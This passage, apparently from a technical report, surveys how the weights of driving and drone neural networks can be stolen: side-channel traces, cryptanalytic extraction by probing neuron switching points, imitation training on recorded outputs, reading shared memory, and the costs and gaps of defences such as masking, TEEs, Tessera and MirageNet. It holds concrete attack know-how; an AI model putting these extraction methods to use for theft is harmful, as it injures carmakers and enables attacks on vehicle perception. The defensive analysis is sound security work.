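For the 8-layer network, even 150,000 perfect traces did not give an exact copy. But a copy made from 5,000 traces classified pictures as accurately as the original, which was right 84% of the time. Rounding hides a weight's last digit from the thief, but it also makes that digit unimportant to the network. When Qaiss and colleagues made one weight slightly wrong, the error disappeared from the running total within a few additions in more than 80% of cases. If a wrong weight changes a result from −3 to −4, the next step turns both into zero. A weight whose input is always zero can have any value without affecting the output. Ciphers, by contrast, are designed so that a single wrong bit in the key scrambles the whole output.

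Some errors do matter, but the thief can correct them. In the last layer, he sometimes can't tell a set of weights from the same set with all the signs reversed. If he picks the wrong set, the copy consistently misidentifies one class of object, such as trucks. He can find the mistake by testing the copy on a few labelled pictures, then reverse the signs back.

Qaiss and colleagues used approximate copies of the network, made from 5,000 noise-free traces, to calculate small changes that would make the original network misclassify pictures. The altered pictures fooled the original about as often as pictures altered using its true weights. With real traces, an attacker would still have to deal with noise.

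A thief who recovers only the early layers can keep those and train the rest himself. In experiments, this took fewer labelled pictures than training the whole network from scratch, and altered pictures designed using the resulting network fooled the original more often. But a thief would probably start from a freely available network, whose early layers detect much the same simple patterns, so the stolen layers may save him little work in making a product. They are more useful to an attacker who wants to deceive this particular network.

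### Defences and what they cost

Horvath and colleagues report that Nvidia acknowledged the BarraCUDA findings and recommended that users follow its guidelines for preventing physical access and information leakage. That advice is reasonable for a computer in a locked room, but a carmaker can't follow it because it sells the computer along with the car.

A metal cover keeps radio emissions in, so it should stop any attack from a metre away. The survey *Securing Deep Learning Hardware* (Mohammadi, Hashemi and Mohammadi, 2025) notes that shielding takes up space and is expensive but hardly slows the chip. The device's owner can remove the cover unless it is permanent. The cover would also have to enclose the power supply, since BarraCUDA got its signal from the capacitors there.

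Extra circuits that switch at random can add noise to the signal. If they double the noise, the thief needs about four times as many traces, which would have extended BarraCUDA's ten days of recording to forty. A patient thief can wait that long. The extra circuits also use power whenever the vehicle operates, which is a particular drawback in a small drone. Balanced logic instead removes the signal by switching the same number of bits in every operation, whatever the data, but it makes the chip larger and slower.

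Another defence is to change the order of the multiplications at random in every run. In a window with 27 weights, the weight the thief is looking for then comes up at the expected moment in only one trace out of 27. The correlation falls to 1/27, and the number of traces needed rises by a factor of 27², or 729. The thief would need about 219 million traces instead of 300,000, which would take 73 days to record at the 3 million a day that BarraCUDA recorded on the Orin Nano. Adding up the signal from all 27 moments reduces the factor to roughly 27 and the time to about three days. Shuffling needs few random numbers, but it works only if the chip does the multiplications one after another, so an accelerator that does more of them at once has less to shuffle.

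Horvath and colleagues also suggest starting each sum from the bias instead of from zero, which adds no arithmetic because the chip has to add the bias at some point anyway. The thief would then have to guess the bias and the first weight together, from more than a billion possible pairs instead of 35,330 values. This doesn't work on the 8-bit networks they tested, where the bias has a different number format from the running total, and it doesn't protect layers without biases.

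Masking gives the strongest protection. Suppose the input is 12. The chip draws a random number, say 37, and multiplies the weight by 49 (12 + 37) and by 37. The difference between the two products is the weight times 12, but the chip keeps two running totals and never computes that difference along the way. It draws a new random number for every run, so the thief can't predict the bits in either total. He has to combine the signals from both totals, which takes many more traces. Attackers have done this with encryption chips, but Brosch and colleagues knew of no such attack on a masked neural network.

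Masking at least doubles the multiplications in this example. It also needs a constant supply of random numbers and special circuits to check whether a result is negative without combining the two totals. A large driving network has little time to spare for this. Alpamayo-R1 already takes 99 of the 100 milliseconds that Parsa and colleagues allow for immediate control, so a carmaker would need a much faster chip to mask all of it. Brosch and colleagues recommend masking and shuffling mainly for small accelerators that do fewer than 15 calculations at once. They argue that in larger accelerators, the parallel work already hides the weights from anyone who measures only the whole chip's power use, so a maker needs further protection only against a probe held close to the chip.

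## Can a network be copied by recording its inputs and outputs?

A network can be copied this way, but only approximately. A thief who records a detector's outputs for about 10,000 road images can train a working copy that scores 70 to 85% as well as the original. Solving for the weights gives a far closer copy, but researchers have done this only for networks, or parts of networks, with up to about a million weights. Both methods are forms of query extraction, where a query is an input whose output the thief can see. Encrypting the weights doesn't prevent either method, because the thief never has to read the file that stores them.

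### How a neuron's switching point reveals its weights

The neuron described earlier that responds to the right-hand edge of a lane marking has the weights 1, 0 and −1 and a bias of −0.2. Suppose it belongs to a small network in which the next layer multiplies its output by 3 and adds the results of other neurons. The thief sees only the final sum. He holds the second pixel at 0.5 and the third at 0.1, and slowly raises the first. Below 0.3 the neuron's total is negative, so it contributes nothing. At 0.3 it switches on, and from there the final sum rises by an extra 3 per unit of brightness. The other neurons don't affect this change in slope as long as none of them switches at the same point.

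The thief then raises and lowers each pixel slightly around the switching point and measures how much the slope of the output changes there:

| Pixels he changes | Change in slope |
|---|---|
| First | 3 |
| Second | 0 |
| Third | 3 |
| First and third together | 0 |

The first three rows give the relative sizes of the weights, 1 : 0 : 1. In the last row, the effects of the first and third weights cancel out, so these weights have opposite signs. The switching point gives the bias, since 0.3 − 0.1 + b must be zero there. The thief can't separate the weights from the factor of 3, but as explained earlier, this doesn't affect the results.

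He still doesn't know on which side of the point the neuron is active, because a neuron with the weights −1, 0 and 1 and a bias of 0.2 would switch at the same place. Once he has worked this out for every neuron in the layer, he can calculate the layer's outputs himself and repeat the procedure on the next layer.

### From two layers to a million weights

Jagielski and colleagues developed the first practical attack of this kind, which worked on networks with one hidden layer (a layer between input and output). Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov extended it to deeper networks in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2020). They extracted a network for recognising handwritten digits, which had about 100,000 weights, in under an hour with about 3 million queries. The copy's outputs never differed from the original's by more than about a thirty-millionth. However, that network had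 only one hidden layer. The deepest network they extracted had three hidden layers and 1,110 weights and biases.

Finding the active side of each neuron was the slowest step. Trying every combination for a layer of 256 neurons would take 2²⁵⁶ attempts. In 2024 a team that included the cryptographer Adi Shamir found a way to do it in time that grows only as a fixed power of the network's size. Recovering the weights themselves in deep networks was still difficult. *Navigating the Deep* (2025) reports that earlier attacks had recovered weights from at most three layers, and presents a method for recovering them from deeper layers.

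All these attacks need the network's raw numerical outputs. *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting*, presented in 2025 by Carlini, Chávez-Saab, Shamir and colleagues, describes an attack that needs only the final label, such as "dog" or "car". The thief looks for inputs at which the label changes. These inputs form a border made of flat pieces, which bends wherever a neuron switches. The bends reveal the weights much as the changes in slope do.

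The team reported extracting a network with 935,370 weights and biases, but *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* (Ito, Miura and Todo, 2026) points out that the experiment used the network's internal values, which a thief would not have. The experiment also left out the time needed to sort the bends by neuron. In *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks*, Chen, Tang and colleagues (2026) estimate that with this step the first layer alone would have taken 826,000 hours. Their own sorting method cut that to about six hours, although they too used internal values to find the bends.

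According to *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* (2025), a single neuron that is almost always active can also block the attack, and finding inputs at which such a neuron switches off becomes exponentially harder in deeper networks. The paper proposes recovering the missing weights from later layers instead.

In September 2026, Ito and colleagues carried out the first complete label-only extraction of deep, trained networks without any internal access. The networks had four or six hidden layers of just 16 neurons each, with at most about 14,000 weights in total. The copies gave the same label as the originals for over 98% of 100,000 test inputs made of random numbers, but agreement on real pictures could be higher or lower.

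Attacks on convolutional networks, the usual type for images, are also at an early stage. Chen and colleagues recovered the convolutional layers of LeNet-5, a small network from the 1990s, using only its output labels. Recovering about 2,550 weights took 12.65 hours and about 2 billion queries. That many queries would take six and a half years on a network that needs 99 milliseconds per run, as Alpamayo-R1 does. A thief may not need to know the architecture beforehand. Liu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting CNNs in the Unknown-Architecture and Feedback-Agnostic Setting*, worked out the architecture of every small convolutional network they tested, with only a few extra queries.

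### Why vehicle networks are still out of reach

Driving networks are much larger than any network researchers have extracted. The current network in openpilot, the open-source driver-assistance software, has about 382 million weights, according to *Lao Siji* (2026), a study that adapts the network to follow a route. Tesla's network has about 10 billion.

Low precision is a weaker barrier than it once seemed. The thief compares the outputs for nearly identical inputs, and rounding can erase the difference between them. Qaiss and colleagues wrote in November 2026 that such attacks typically need 64-bit numbers and don't apply to the 16-bit convolutional networks they studied. In December 2026, Zheng, Chen and Dong reported recovering a complete transformer block that had about 1.05 million weights and ran on 16-bit numbers (*Cryptanalytic Extraction of a Single Full Transformer Block under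 Finite Precision*). They used less than half a query per weight, because each query returned 256 numbers. The copy's outputs were off by about 0.1% in one 16-bit format and at most 0.8% in another.

A carmaker can therefore no longer rely on 16-bit rounding to protect its weights. Zheng and colleagues did not test 8-bit integers, which many vehicles use and which round much more coarsely. They also attacked a single synthetic block, while the reasoning part of Alpamayo 1 has 36 blocks in a row. They mention an attack from around the same time that targets several blocks at once, but it worked on small synthetic networks that calculated with 128-bit numbers.

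They also assumed that the thief can feed any numbers into the block and read its complete output. In a car, a block's inputs come from the layers before it, and the first layer receives pictures from the cameras. A thief would have to bypass the cameras and send pictures straight to the computer. If he held a screen in front of the lens instead, the camera's noise would be far larger than the differences he has to measure.

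Jagielski and colleagues proved that no method can copy every network efficiently, even with perfect access. An engineer could design a network that outputs zero for all but a tiny share of possible inputs, and a thief might never try an input from that share. Trained networks are not normally built this way, but a driving network may have learned a response to a rare situation that a thief's queries never include.

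### Training an imitator

Imitation avoids most of these obstacles. The method is the distillation described earlier, except that the thief has only the original's recorded answers, not its weights. Training minimises a loss, a number that measures how far the two networks disagree. *Efficient Data-Free Model Stealing with Label Diversity* (2024) uses the sum of the differences between their scores:

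L = |V₁ − C₁| + |V₂ − C₂| + … + |Vₖ − Cₖ|

V is the original network's score for each of k types of object, C is the copy's, and the loss is the sum of the absolute differences between them. If the original rates an object 70% pedestrian, 25% cyclist and 5% signpost, and the copy says 60%, 30% and 10%, the loss is 0.10 + 0.05 + 0.05 = 0.20. The original's weights don't appear in the formula, so the size and precision of the original network hardly matter. Jagielski and colleagues used imitation against an image classifier that its owner had trained on a billion private pictures.

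Object detectors are harder to imitate because they usually return only a final list of boxes, each with a type and a confidence score. Li, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *MEAOD*, therefore treated the boxes as ordinary labels. They trained the originals on 60,655 labelled driving images. For the queries they used road pictures from a different collection, choosing those on which the half-trained copy was least certain, and added internet pictures of rarer objects such as traffic cones. After 10,000 queries, the results were:

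| Original | Copy | Original's score | Copy's score | Copy as share of original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5 | YOLOv5 | 0.719 | 0.579 | 81% |
| YOLOv7 | YOLOv7 | 0.794 | 0.554 | 70% |
| YOLOv7 | YOLOv5 | 0.794 | 0.576 | 73% |
| Fast R-CNN | YOLOv5 | 0.615 | 0.523 | 85% |

The names stand for published detector architectures. The score runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when a detector finds more objects with fewer false alarms. A box counts as correct if its overlap with the true box is at least half of the area the two cover together. Using the original's architecture gave the thief no clear advantage. More queries raised the copy's score, but even with 25,000 queries the copy of YOLOv5 levelled off at about 86% of the original's score. This may be partly because the copy is also trained on the original's mistakes, such as objects it missed.

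Training the copy of YOLOv5 took 28 hours on two graphics cards, compared with 81 hours for the original. At $2 per GPU hour, the shorter training saves only about $210. Labelling 60,655 images by hand would cost about $100,000 at the ten minutes per image and $10 an hour assumed earlier, so the thief saves mainly on labels. A copy that finds clearly fewer objects than the original is a poor basis for a car's perception system, though a maker of cheap drones might accept it.

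*Emerging AI Security Threats for Autonomous Cars* (Lekkala, Motwani and colleagues, 2021) reported closer copies. A copy of a pedestrian detector reached an overlap score of 85.7%, compared with 96.1% for the original. A copy of a traffic-sign classifier, trained only on the original's outputs for random square blobs, had the right sign among its five best guesses 91.69% of the time, compared with 97% for the original. This is a lenient test because there are only 43 signs. The researchers work for a Bosch company and were developing a product to protect against such attacks. They don't state how many queries they used.

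In their pedestrian experiment, noise designed with the copy fooled the original network at a strength of 7%, while noise designed with the original itself needed 5%. An imperfect copy may therefore be good enough for someone who wants to deceive the original.

The pictures used to query the original network have to resemble those it was trained on. *MAZE* (2020) reports that one copy reached 89% of the original's accuracy when the thief queried the original with similar pictures, while another reached only 52% with pictures that looked quite different. Similarity matters even more for detectors, because they usually return nothing for unfamiliar scenes. This requirement hardly hinders someone copying a driving network, since they can film roads themselves.

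### Copying how a car drives

A thief can also imitate an end-to-end network by recording its camera images and the paths it outputs. *Stealing Deep Reinforcement Learning Models for Fun and Profit* (2020) similarly treats copying networks trained by trial and error as learning from a demonstrator.

Small errors add up when such a copy drives. If it steers slightly too far to the right, it soon reaches a position the original was never in, and the recordings don't show how to get back. *Lao Siji* deals with the same problem in openpilot by letting the network drive through reconstructed scenes and training it on the situations it gets into. A thief could do this by recording what a stolen car's computer outputs in each of those situations and training the copy on the results. He would have to feed the computer artificial camera images, which takes more access than driving the car.

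*Play the Imitation Game* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2022) describes TaskMaster, an attack that copied part of a driving system to within centimetres using only 25 seconds of sensor data. The attack is sometimes relevant to stolen networks, but its target was a Kalman filter, not a neural network. The filter predicts a car's position from its motion, then corrects the prediction with satellite and lidar measurements. The secret is how much the filter relies on each source. The researchers reduced this to 13 adjustable values, which 1,000 data points can determine well.

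They tested the attack on a filter they had built themselves and on the one in Baidu's Apollo driving system, using recorded sensor data:

| What the thief records | Copy's deviation from the researchers' filter | Copy's deviation from Baidu's filter |
|---|---|---|
| The filter's inputs and outputs | 3 to 9 cm | 0.4 to 1.2 m |
| Sensor data and the controller's outputs | 1 to 4 cm | 0.6 to 1.3 m |
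| The car's movements, from a car behind it | 0.6 to 5.7 m | 1.3 to 3.1 m |

The centimetre result applies only to the researchers' own filter, whose structure they knew exactly. Baidu's filter is normally accurate to about 5 centimetres, so a copy that deviates by half a metre or more has lost most of what the company's engineers spent over six months tuning. The second row is also more favourable to the thief than it looks, because the controller's outputs included a planned position and heading as well as the movements of the wheel and pedals. Since 13 values in a commercial product were this hard to recover, the experiment gives little reason to expect an exact copy of a network with millions of weights.

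### What the owner of a car can see

An online service can count a customer's queries and close the account, but the owner of a car can run its network for as long as he likes. At ten pictures a second, the network processes 10,000 in 17 minutes. Consecutive pictures are almost identical, so he could keep only one a second, and he would still have 10,000 in under three hours.

However, the car's owner sees much less of each output. *Runtime Stealthy Perception Attacks against DNN-based Adaptive Cruise Control Systems* (2023) reports that an earlier openpilot network produced 6,472 numbers per run. From the driver's seat, the owner can observe the steering, acceleration, braking and whatever the display shows. Steering and braking alone are of limited use to a competitor, who can record the same things from careful human drivers, as XPeng does.

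The display may be more useful. If it shows the surrounding vehicles and lane lines, an owner can collect labelled pictures by filming both the screen and the road, without opening any hardware. The labels would be rough, because a display can lag behind the cameras and leave out objects.

Someone who controls the car's main operating system can get much better data by reading the network's outputs directly, as Tencent's researchers did with Tesla's rain-detection network. On HW4, the main operating system can't read the weights, but the driving software presumably still has to receive the network's results in readable form. An attacker might therefore still be able to imitate the network without breaking the encryption of the weights.

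### Blurred outputs and query limits

Li and colleagues suggest randomly lowering the confidence of some correct detections, so that a thief who discards uncertain detections also discards these correct ones. They concede that this could also affect normal users. In a car, the lowered confidence could make the driving program ignore a pedestrian or react too late.

A thief with unlimited queries can also remove random noise easily. If the noise shifts a score by about 0.1, averaging the scores from 100 runs of the same picture reduces the error to about 0.01. The maker can prevent this by calculating the noise from the picture, so that the same picture always gets the same noise, but the thief can then average over slightly altered versions of the picture.

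Hiding the scores altogether doesn't stop imitation either. In *Towards Data-Free Model Stealing in a Hard Label Setting* (2022), a copy trained using only the original's top label for each image classified small pictures with 83.37% accuracy. Defences for image classifiers, such as *D-ADD* (2025), don't transfer directly to a car, because its other programs need exact positions and distances.

A maker can safely withhold or reduce the precision of only the data that the driving program doesn't use. It could round positions on the display to the nearest half metre and leave confidence scores out of the diagnostic data. This makes labels collected by filming the display less accurate without affecting braking, but it does nothing to stop someone who reads the outputs inside the computer.

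Limits on the number of queries are poorly suited to cars. A limit low enough to stop an imitator would disable the car within an hour. A lifetime limit is also a poor defense against someone who solves for the weights. Zheng and colleagues needed fewer than 500,000 queries for their block, while a car that drives for an hour a day processes about 13 million pictures a year at ten a second. A robotaxi that runs for 20 hours a day processes 20 times as many.

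Other defences are meant to detect unusual queries. Zhang and colleagues point out that these are designed for an online service whose owner can inspect every query, and that a thief who records a car's normal driving never has to send any. Checking where the pictures come from is more promising. If each camera signs its pictures and the computer rejects unsigned ones, a thief can't feed in the artificial inputs needed to solve for the weights or to test the network on scenes of his choice. He can still record the network's outputs on real roads. Encrypting the messages between the car's computers, which Zhang and colleagues recommend, would make that harder, but a thief who controls the computer that decrypts them can still read them.

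## Can encryption and trusted hardware hide the weights while the network runs?

Encryption and trusted hardware can hide the weights from someone who controls the operating system if the chip decrypts them only where the operating system can't reach. Tesla's HW4 computer works roughly like this, although the Berlin researchers could still recover its key. Nvidia's public documentation for its car and robot computers describes nothing comparable. Researchers have proposed many schemes for ordinary chips, but most of those with published tests either slow the network too much for a moving vehicle or expose most of what a thief wants.

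On Nvidia's Jetson computers, which are made for robots and drones, a protected program supplies a passphrase at start-up to unlock the encrypted disk, according to NVIDIA's *Disk Encryption*. The encryption stops someone who takes the storage out of a switched-off drone from reading the weights, but it no longer helps once the computer is running and the weights are in memory.

### Reading weights from shared memory

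In April 2026, Naskar copied the weights of running networks from the memory of a test computer, a Jetson AGX Xavier, whose processor and accelerator share the same main memory. The computer was running two image classifiers, ResNet-18 and MobileNetV2, and a small language network, DistilBERT-Tiny. A separate program with administrator rights located the weights and read them, and the copies matched the originals byte for byte. The attack used no software flaw, because the system allowed its administrator to read any part of memory.

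The owner of a development computer like the Xavier has administrator rights from the start. In a finished product, a thief would first have to gain those rights, as Tencent's researchers did through software flaws and the Berlin team did with a voltage drop. Once the thief has them, nothing else on this kind of computer protects the weights.

### How Tessera would decrypt the weights

Naskar's proposed remedy, Tessera, puts a decryption circuit between main memory and the accelerator. It would work as follows:

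1. The developer encrypts the weights with a random key and encrypts that key for one particular device, as described earlier. The encrypted key comes with a hash that identifies the program allowed to use the network.
2. When a program wants to run the network, a security processor inside the chip decrypts the key and checks the program's signature against the hash. If they match, it passes the key to the decryption circuit over a connection that the main processor can't read.
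3. The accelerator fetches the weights from main memory in blocks of 64 bytes. While it waits for a block, the circuit uses the key and a counter to compute a keystream, a series of bits that looks random.
4. When the block arrives, the circuit combines it with the keystream and writes the decrypted weights to the accelerator's internal memory. The chip blocks the main processor from reading that memory.
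5. If another program needs the accelerator, the hardware first erases the decrypted weights and the key.

Main memory therefore never contains anything but encrypted weights, and the accelerator holds only the small part of the network it is working on.

The circuit combines each block with the keystream by XOR, written ⊕, which gives 1 if two bits differ and 0 if they are the same. Applying the same keystream a second time restores the original. But each keystream must encrypt only one block. Suppose a careless designer used the same counter, and so the same keystream, for two weights:

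| | First weight | Second weight |
|---|---|---|
| Weight | 00010111 (23) | 00000000 (0) |
| Keystream | 10110010 | 10110010 |
| Encrypted weight | 10100101 | 10110010 |

A thief who XORs the two encrypted weights gets 00010111, which is the first weight, without knowing the key. With M for a weight, C for its encrypted form and K for the keystream, the keystream cancels out:

C₁ ⊕ C₂ = (M₁ ⊕ K) ⊕ (M₂ ⊕ K) = M₁ ⊕ M₂

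Many networks contain many zero weights, and each zero would expose the weight paired with it. Even if neither weight in a pair is zero, the thief would learn which of their bits differ.

Tessera avoids this by making each block's counter from a random number chosen for each network, followed by the block's memory address divided by 64, so no two blocks share a counter. If an attacker moves an encrypted block to another address, the circuit uses the wrong keystream and produces nonsense. The random number has to change with every update that keeps the same key. Otherwise, a thief could XOR the old and new files and see which bits of each weight had changed.

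Naskar's formula needs a correction before anyone builds the circuit. It supplies one counter value for each 64-byte block, but the cipher, AES, produces only 16 bytes of keystream from each value, so a block needs four. Numbering the memory in 16-byte steps would solve the problem, and the 32 bits set aside for the numbering would still cover 64 gigabytes. The developer also has to know in advance where in memory the weights will be, which is easier for a carmaker that controls all the software than for the maker of a phone app.

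### What Tessera would cost, and what it leaves open

On three test computers, calculating the keystream took 4 to 17 nanoseconds, and fetching data from memory took 39 to 72. The keystream should therefore be ready before the data arrives, so only the XOR should add a delay. Naskar projects that this would reduce memory bandwidth by 1.6%.

The paper compares against encryption that works on whole pages of 4,096 bytes. If the accelerator needs only 128 bytes, it must still fetch the full page, which is 32 times as much data. Naskar estimates a fivefold increase for ResNet-18 as a whole. This overhead disappears when the accelerator reads at least a page at a time, as it can with the large tables of weights that make up most of a big driving network. Current chips may avoid the overhead entirely. Nvidia's memory encryption uses a form of AES that can decrypt each 16-byte block separately,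 and the company describes the added delay as low.

The circuit would take up about 0.04 square millimetres of the chip and use 90 milliwatts at 22.4 gigabytes per second. Running a 10-gigabyte network ten times a second requires reading at least 100 gigabytes per second, so it would take four or five such circuits. Together they would use about 0.4 watts, which even a small drone could supply.

Nobody has built Tessera in silicon. The projections combine measurements on existing computers with a simplified model that omits factors such as other parts of the chip competing for memory. Naskar also excludes fault injection and side channels, the two methods that matter most when a thief owns the machine. If a voltage drop let a thief run his own program on the security processor, he could probably get the key, as on HW4. The decrypted weights in the accelerator would also remain vulnerable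 to side-channel attacks.

Tessera also doesn't check whether anyone has altered the encrypted weights. Flipping a bit in main memory flips the same bit in the decrypted weight, so an attacker could make the network misread a scene without knowing the key. The attacker might also learn something about the weights by watching how the output changes. Naskar considers this the most urgent gap and suggests storing a short check value with each block, but has not yet worked out how much time the checks would take.

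### Running the whole network in a trusted execution environment

Many chips already have a trusted execution environment (TEE). Arm's TrustZone, for example, separates a secure part of the processor from the main operating system. A maker could run the whole network in the secure part, but it usually can't use the accelerator and has little memory.

Zhang, Gong and colleagues (2023), in *No Privacy Left Outside*, measured how much Intel's SGX, another kind of TEE, slows a network on a desktop computer. ResNet-18 processed 7.67 pictures per second inside SGX and 288.56 on an unprotected graphics card, which is about 38 times as fast. The card was an old model, so the gap could be larger with a modern accelerator.

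Sun, Jiang and colleagues (2025) enlarged the secure memory on the two boards they used in *TensorShield*, but it still came to only 64 megabytes on one and 32 on the other. A 10-megabyte drone detector would fit, but a 10-gigabyte driving network is more than 150 times the size of the larger board's secure memory. A maker can reserve more memory for the TEE, but then other programs can't use it. T-Slices, a system by Tsiatsikas and colleagues, loads each layer into TrustZone in small pieces. This solves the memory problem without changing the network's accuracy, but the network still runs without the accelerator.

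Their review also covers newer systems that extend the protected area to the accelerator. StrongBox does this for Arm chips whose graphics processor shares main memory with the ordinary processor. ASGARD uses virtualisation, which divides a computer into separate virtual machines, to give a protected machine direct access to the accelerator. In principle, such systems suit vehicles best because they keep the weights hidden and still use the fast hardware. However, the review gives hardly any figures for their delay or memory use, so it doesn't show whether they would be practical in a car. The largest group of the 44 defences it covers, described in 15 papers, instead splits the network into a protected and an unprotected part.

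### What a partly protected network gives away

A partitioned network runs some of its layers in the TEE and the rest on the ordinary accelerator, where a thief can read the weights. Designers assumed the exposed layers would be of little use alone. Zhang and colleagues tested this by attacking five such schemes. In their attack, the thief copies the exposed weights into a freely available network of the same architecture, then trains it on the original's outputs for pictures amounting to less than 1% of the original's training set.

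These are the results for a ResNet-18 that sorts small pictures into 100 classes:

| What runs in the TEE | Accuracy of the thief's copy |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 82% |
| The last layer | 70% |
| The first four layers | 78% |
| The 1% of weights with the largest values | 75% |
| A random 20% of the layers | 79% |
| Only the steps between layers, with disguised weights outside | 79% |
| Everything | 15% |

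Across three networks and four image datasets, copies made with the exposed weights were on average 3.8 to 4.3 times as accurate as copies made without them. The figure for a completely unprotected network was also 4.3, so some of the schemes gave almost no protection. ShadowNet disguises its weights, but the attackers recovered 95% of them.

Putting more layers in the TEE helps, but soon leaves little reason to split the network. A scheme that shields the last layers first had to put an average of 82% of the computation in the TEE to match the protection of a fully shielded network. In eight of the 12 cases, it had to put all of the computation there. Training changes weights throughout the network, so every exposed layer contains some of the training the owner paid for.

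Zhang and colleagues therefore reversed the order in a scheme called TEESlice. They left a freely downloadable network unchanged on the accelerator, attached small additional layers to it, and trained only those layers on private data. The TEE runs the additional layers, which account for about 5% of the computation on average. A thief who reads the accelerator's memory gets only the weights that anyone could download, and in the test above the thief's copy reached 11%. The network was hardly less accurate than one trained in the ordinary way.

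TEESlice suits a company that adapts a free network such as Alpamayo, but not one that trains its whole network itself, because that company has no free part to leave in the open. TEESlice is also much slower than running the network unprotected. Its version of ResNet-18 processed 47 to 65 pictures per second, six to eight times as many as with the whole network in the TEE but only about a fifth as many as on the unprotected card.

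Sun and colleagues instead choose which tables of weights to protect in an already trained network. They rank each table by how much its training improved the network and how far it shifted the network's attention to different parts of a picture. Then they simulate a thief copying the network and protect more tables until the copy is at most one percentage point better than it would be if everything were protected. For a ResNet-18, this required protecting only about 8% of the weights. A scheme that protected the last four layers covered over 85% of the weights and still leaked more. On a phone-type board, the selective method ran on average four to six times as fast as two schemes that protect every layer.

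The selection depends on one simulated attack, so a better attack might extract more from the other 92% of the weights. Even "as safe as protecting everything" is a modest standard for a vehicle, because the attackers in these experiments could make only a limited number of queries and saw only the final label, and someone who controls a car's computer may face neither restriction.

### Disguising the weights on the accelerator

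ShadowNet is one of several schemes in which the accelerator does nearly all the arithmetic using disguised weights. The TEE stores the secret needed to correct the results. A simple disguise shuffles the columns in a table of weights and multiplies each by a secret number.

This fails if the owner adapted a free network, because adaptation usually changes each column only slightly. Suppose a column in the free network is (3, −1, 2), and adaptation turned it into (3.1, −0.9, 2.0). The disguise multiplies it by −2, which gives (−6.2, 1.8, −4.0). The thief compares directions by calculating the cosine of the angle between two columns:

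cos = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + a₃b₃) ÷ (length of a × length of b)

The result is −0.999 for the disguised column and its free counterpart, almost a perfect match except for the reversed sign. For an unrelated column such as (1, 4, −1), it is only 0.16. The thief now knows which column he has, and he can work out from the ratio of the lengths and the reversed sign that the secret number was about −2.

ArrowMatch, an attack on language models, used this kind of comparison, and its inventors proposed a defence, ArrowCloak, that hides the columns' directions. In August 2026, *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure* (2026) presented an attack on ArrowCloak that needs neither queries to the protected network nor any of its training data. A month later, *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection* (2026) described a systematic attack on a family of disguises and proposed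 two new ones to resist it. Driving networks built around an adapted language model could be vulnerable to the same attacks. A carmaker would be unwise to rely on a disguise for the ten or more years that a car stays on the road.

*MirageNet* (Zheng, Li and Ding, 2026) disguises the weights of convolutional networks. It splits each weight into a remainder and a secret mixture of numbers that the whole layer shares. A weight of 5 could become a remainder of 2 plus half of a shared 6. The accelerator multiplies the input by 2 and by 6, and the TEE adds half of the second result to the first. The scheme also shuffles the weights and adds decoys.

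Accuracy stayed the same in all 12 combinations of network and pictures. The disguised network processed 71% as many pictures per second as the baseline, compared with 56% for an earlier scheme called GroupCover. Most of the extra memory holds the shared numbers, and the researchers recommend 4 to 16 sets of these per layer. But they published speeds only for AlexNet, a 2012 network, on tiny pictures, and their baseline was a system with a TEE rather than an unprotected network. The paper seems unfinished, since its summary contains a reminder to insert the real figure for the savings.

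In their tests, a thief who used the disguised weights got a copy only 0.56 times as accurate as the copy made by a thief who ignored them. Any thief can ignore the weights, so this isn't a real advantage over full protection. The faster version of the scheme also has an apparent weakness. It subtracts the same mixture from corresponding weights throughout a layer, which leaves the differences between them unchanged. If weights of 5 and 8 become 2 and 5, the difference is still 3. The tests don't include an attack that exploits this, so the protection could be weaker than the results suggest.

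The numbers that pass between the TEE and the accelerator need protection too, because they can reveal how the disguise works. A TEE can add a random mask r to the input x before the accelerator multiplies it by the weights W, then subtract the mask's effect:

W(x + r) − Wr = Wx

The TEE needs a new mask for every frame, with Wr computed in advance. If these precomputed results took 10 megabytes per frame, an hour of driving at 30 frames a second would use about a terabyte. Computing them on board would take about as much work as running the layers. Reusing masks would reduce this burden but can expose the weights. *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* (2026) describes an attack on a system that built its masks from a fixed precomputed set. The attacker could work out the secret shuffling layer by layer and recover all the weights.

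### What current vehicle and drone computers offer

Nvidia's newer Jetson computers, the Orin and Thor series, encrypt all of main memory by default, according to Nvidia's *Memory Encryption*. The Orin has had this feature since January 2023. It prevents someone who taps the connections to the memory chips from reading the data, but the main chip decrypts the data for any program that reads it. An administrator could presumably still copy weights, as Naskar did on the older Xavier. The memory controller can also restrict a region of memory to certain parts of the main chip. A maker might be able to use this to keep weights where only the accelerator can read them, but Nvidia doesn't describe this use.

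Nvidia's data-centre GPUs have a protected mode called confidential computing. A developer asked on Nvidia's forum how to turn it on in a Jetson Thor and was told that it did not seem to be supported there and was only for separate graphics cards (*Enabling NVIDIA Confidential Computing (CC) and TDISP on Jetson AGX Thor*).

Carmakers that use Nvidia's Thor chip get a different operating system, DriveOS. The features that NVIDIA (2025) lists for version 7.0 are mainly meant to keep attackers from gaining control, and they include no protection for weights in use. DriveOS uses secure boot, refuses older versions of the file system, and disables remote log-in and the command line in finished products. It can also verify that pictures come from the genuine camera.

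According to NVIDIA's *Security Framework*, the DriveOS security services keep root keys secret and rely on virtualisation for isolation. A thief who took over the virtual machine that runs the network would not get those keys, but could probably read the weights in that machine's memory. A carmaker can add its own encryption, but would still need to decrypt the weights somewhere the thief can't reach.

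Tesla and Qualcomm, whose chips many other carmakers use, don't seem to have published comparable documentation for their driving computers. Outsiders learned what they know about Tesla's weight encryption from the people who broke it. A carmaker choosing a chip can ask the supplier for details under a confidentiality agreement. The most useful question is whether an administrator of the main operating system can read the weights while the network runs.

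### A time budget for a camera at 30 frames a second

A camera that takes 30 pictures a second delivers one every 33.3 milliseconds. Suppose reading the picture, tracking objects and planning take 15 milliseconds. That leaves 18.3 for a network that needs 10 without protection, so the protection may slow it down by a factor of 1.8 at most. Applying the published slowdowns to this network gives:

| Protection | Slowdown | Time for the network | Within 18.3 ms? |
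|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 10 ms | Yes |
| Tessera (projected) | 1.02 | 10.2 ms | Yes |
| MirageNet | 1.4 | 14 ms | Perhaps |
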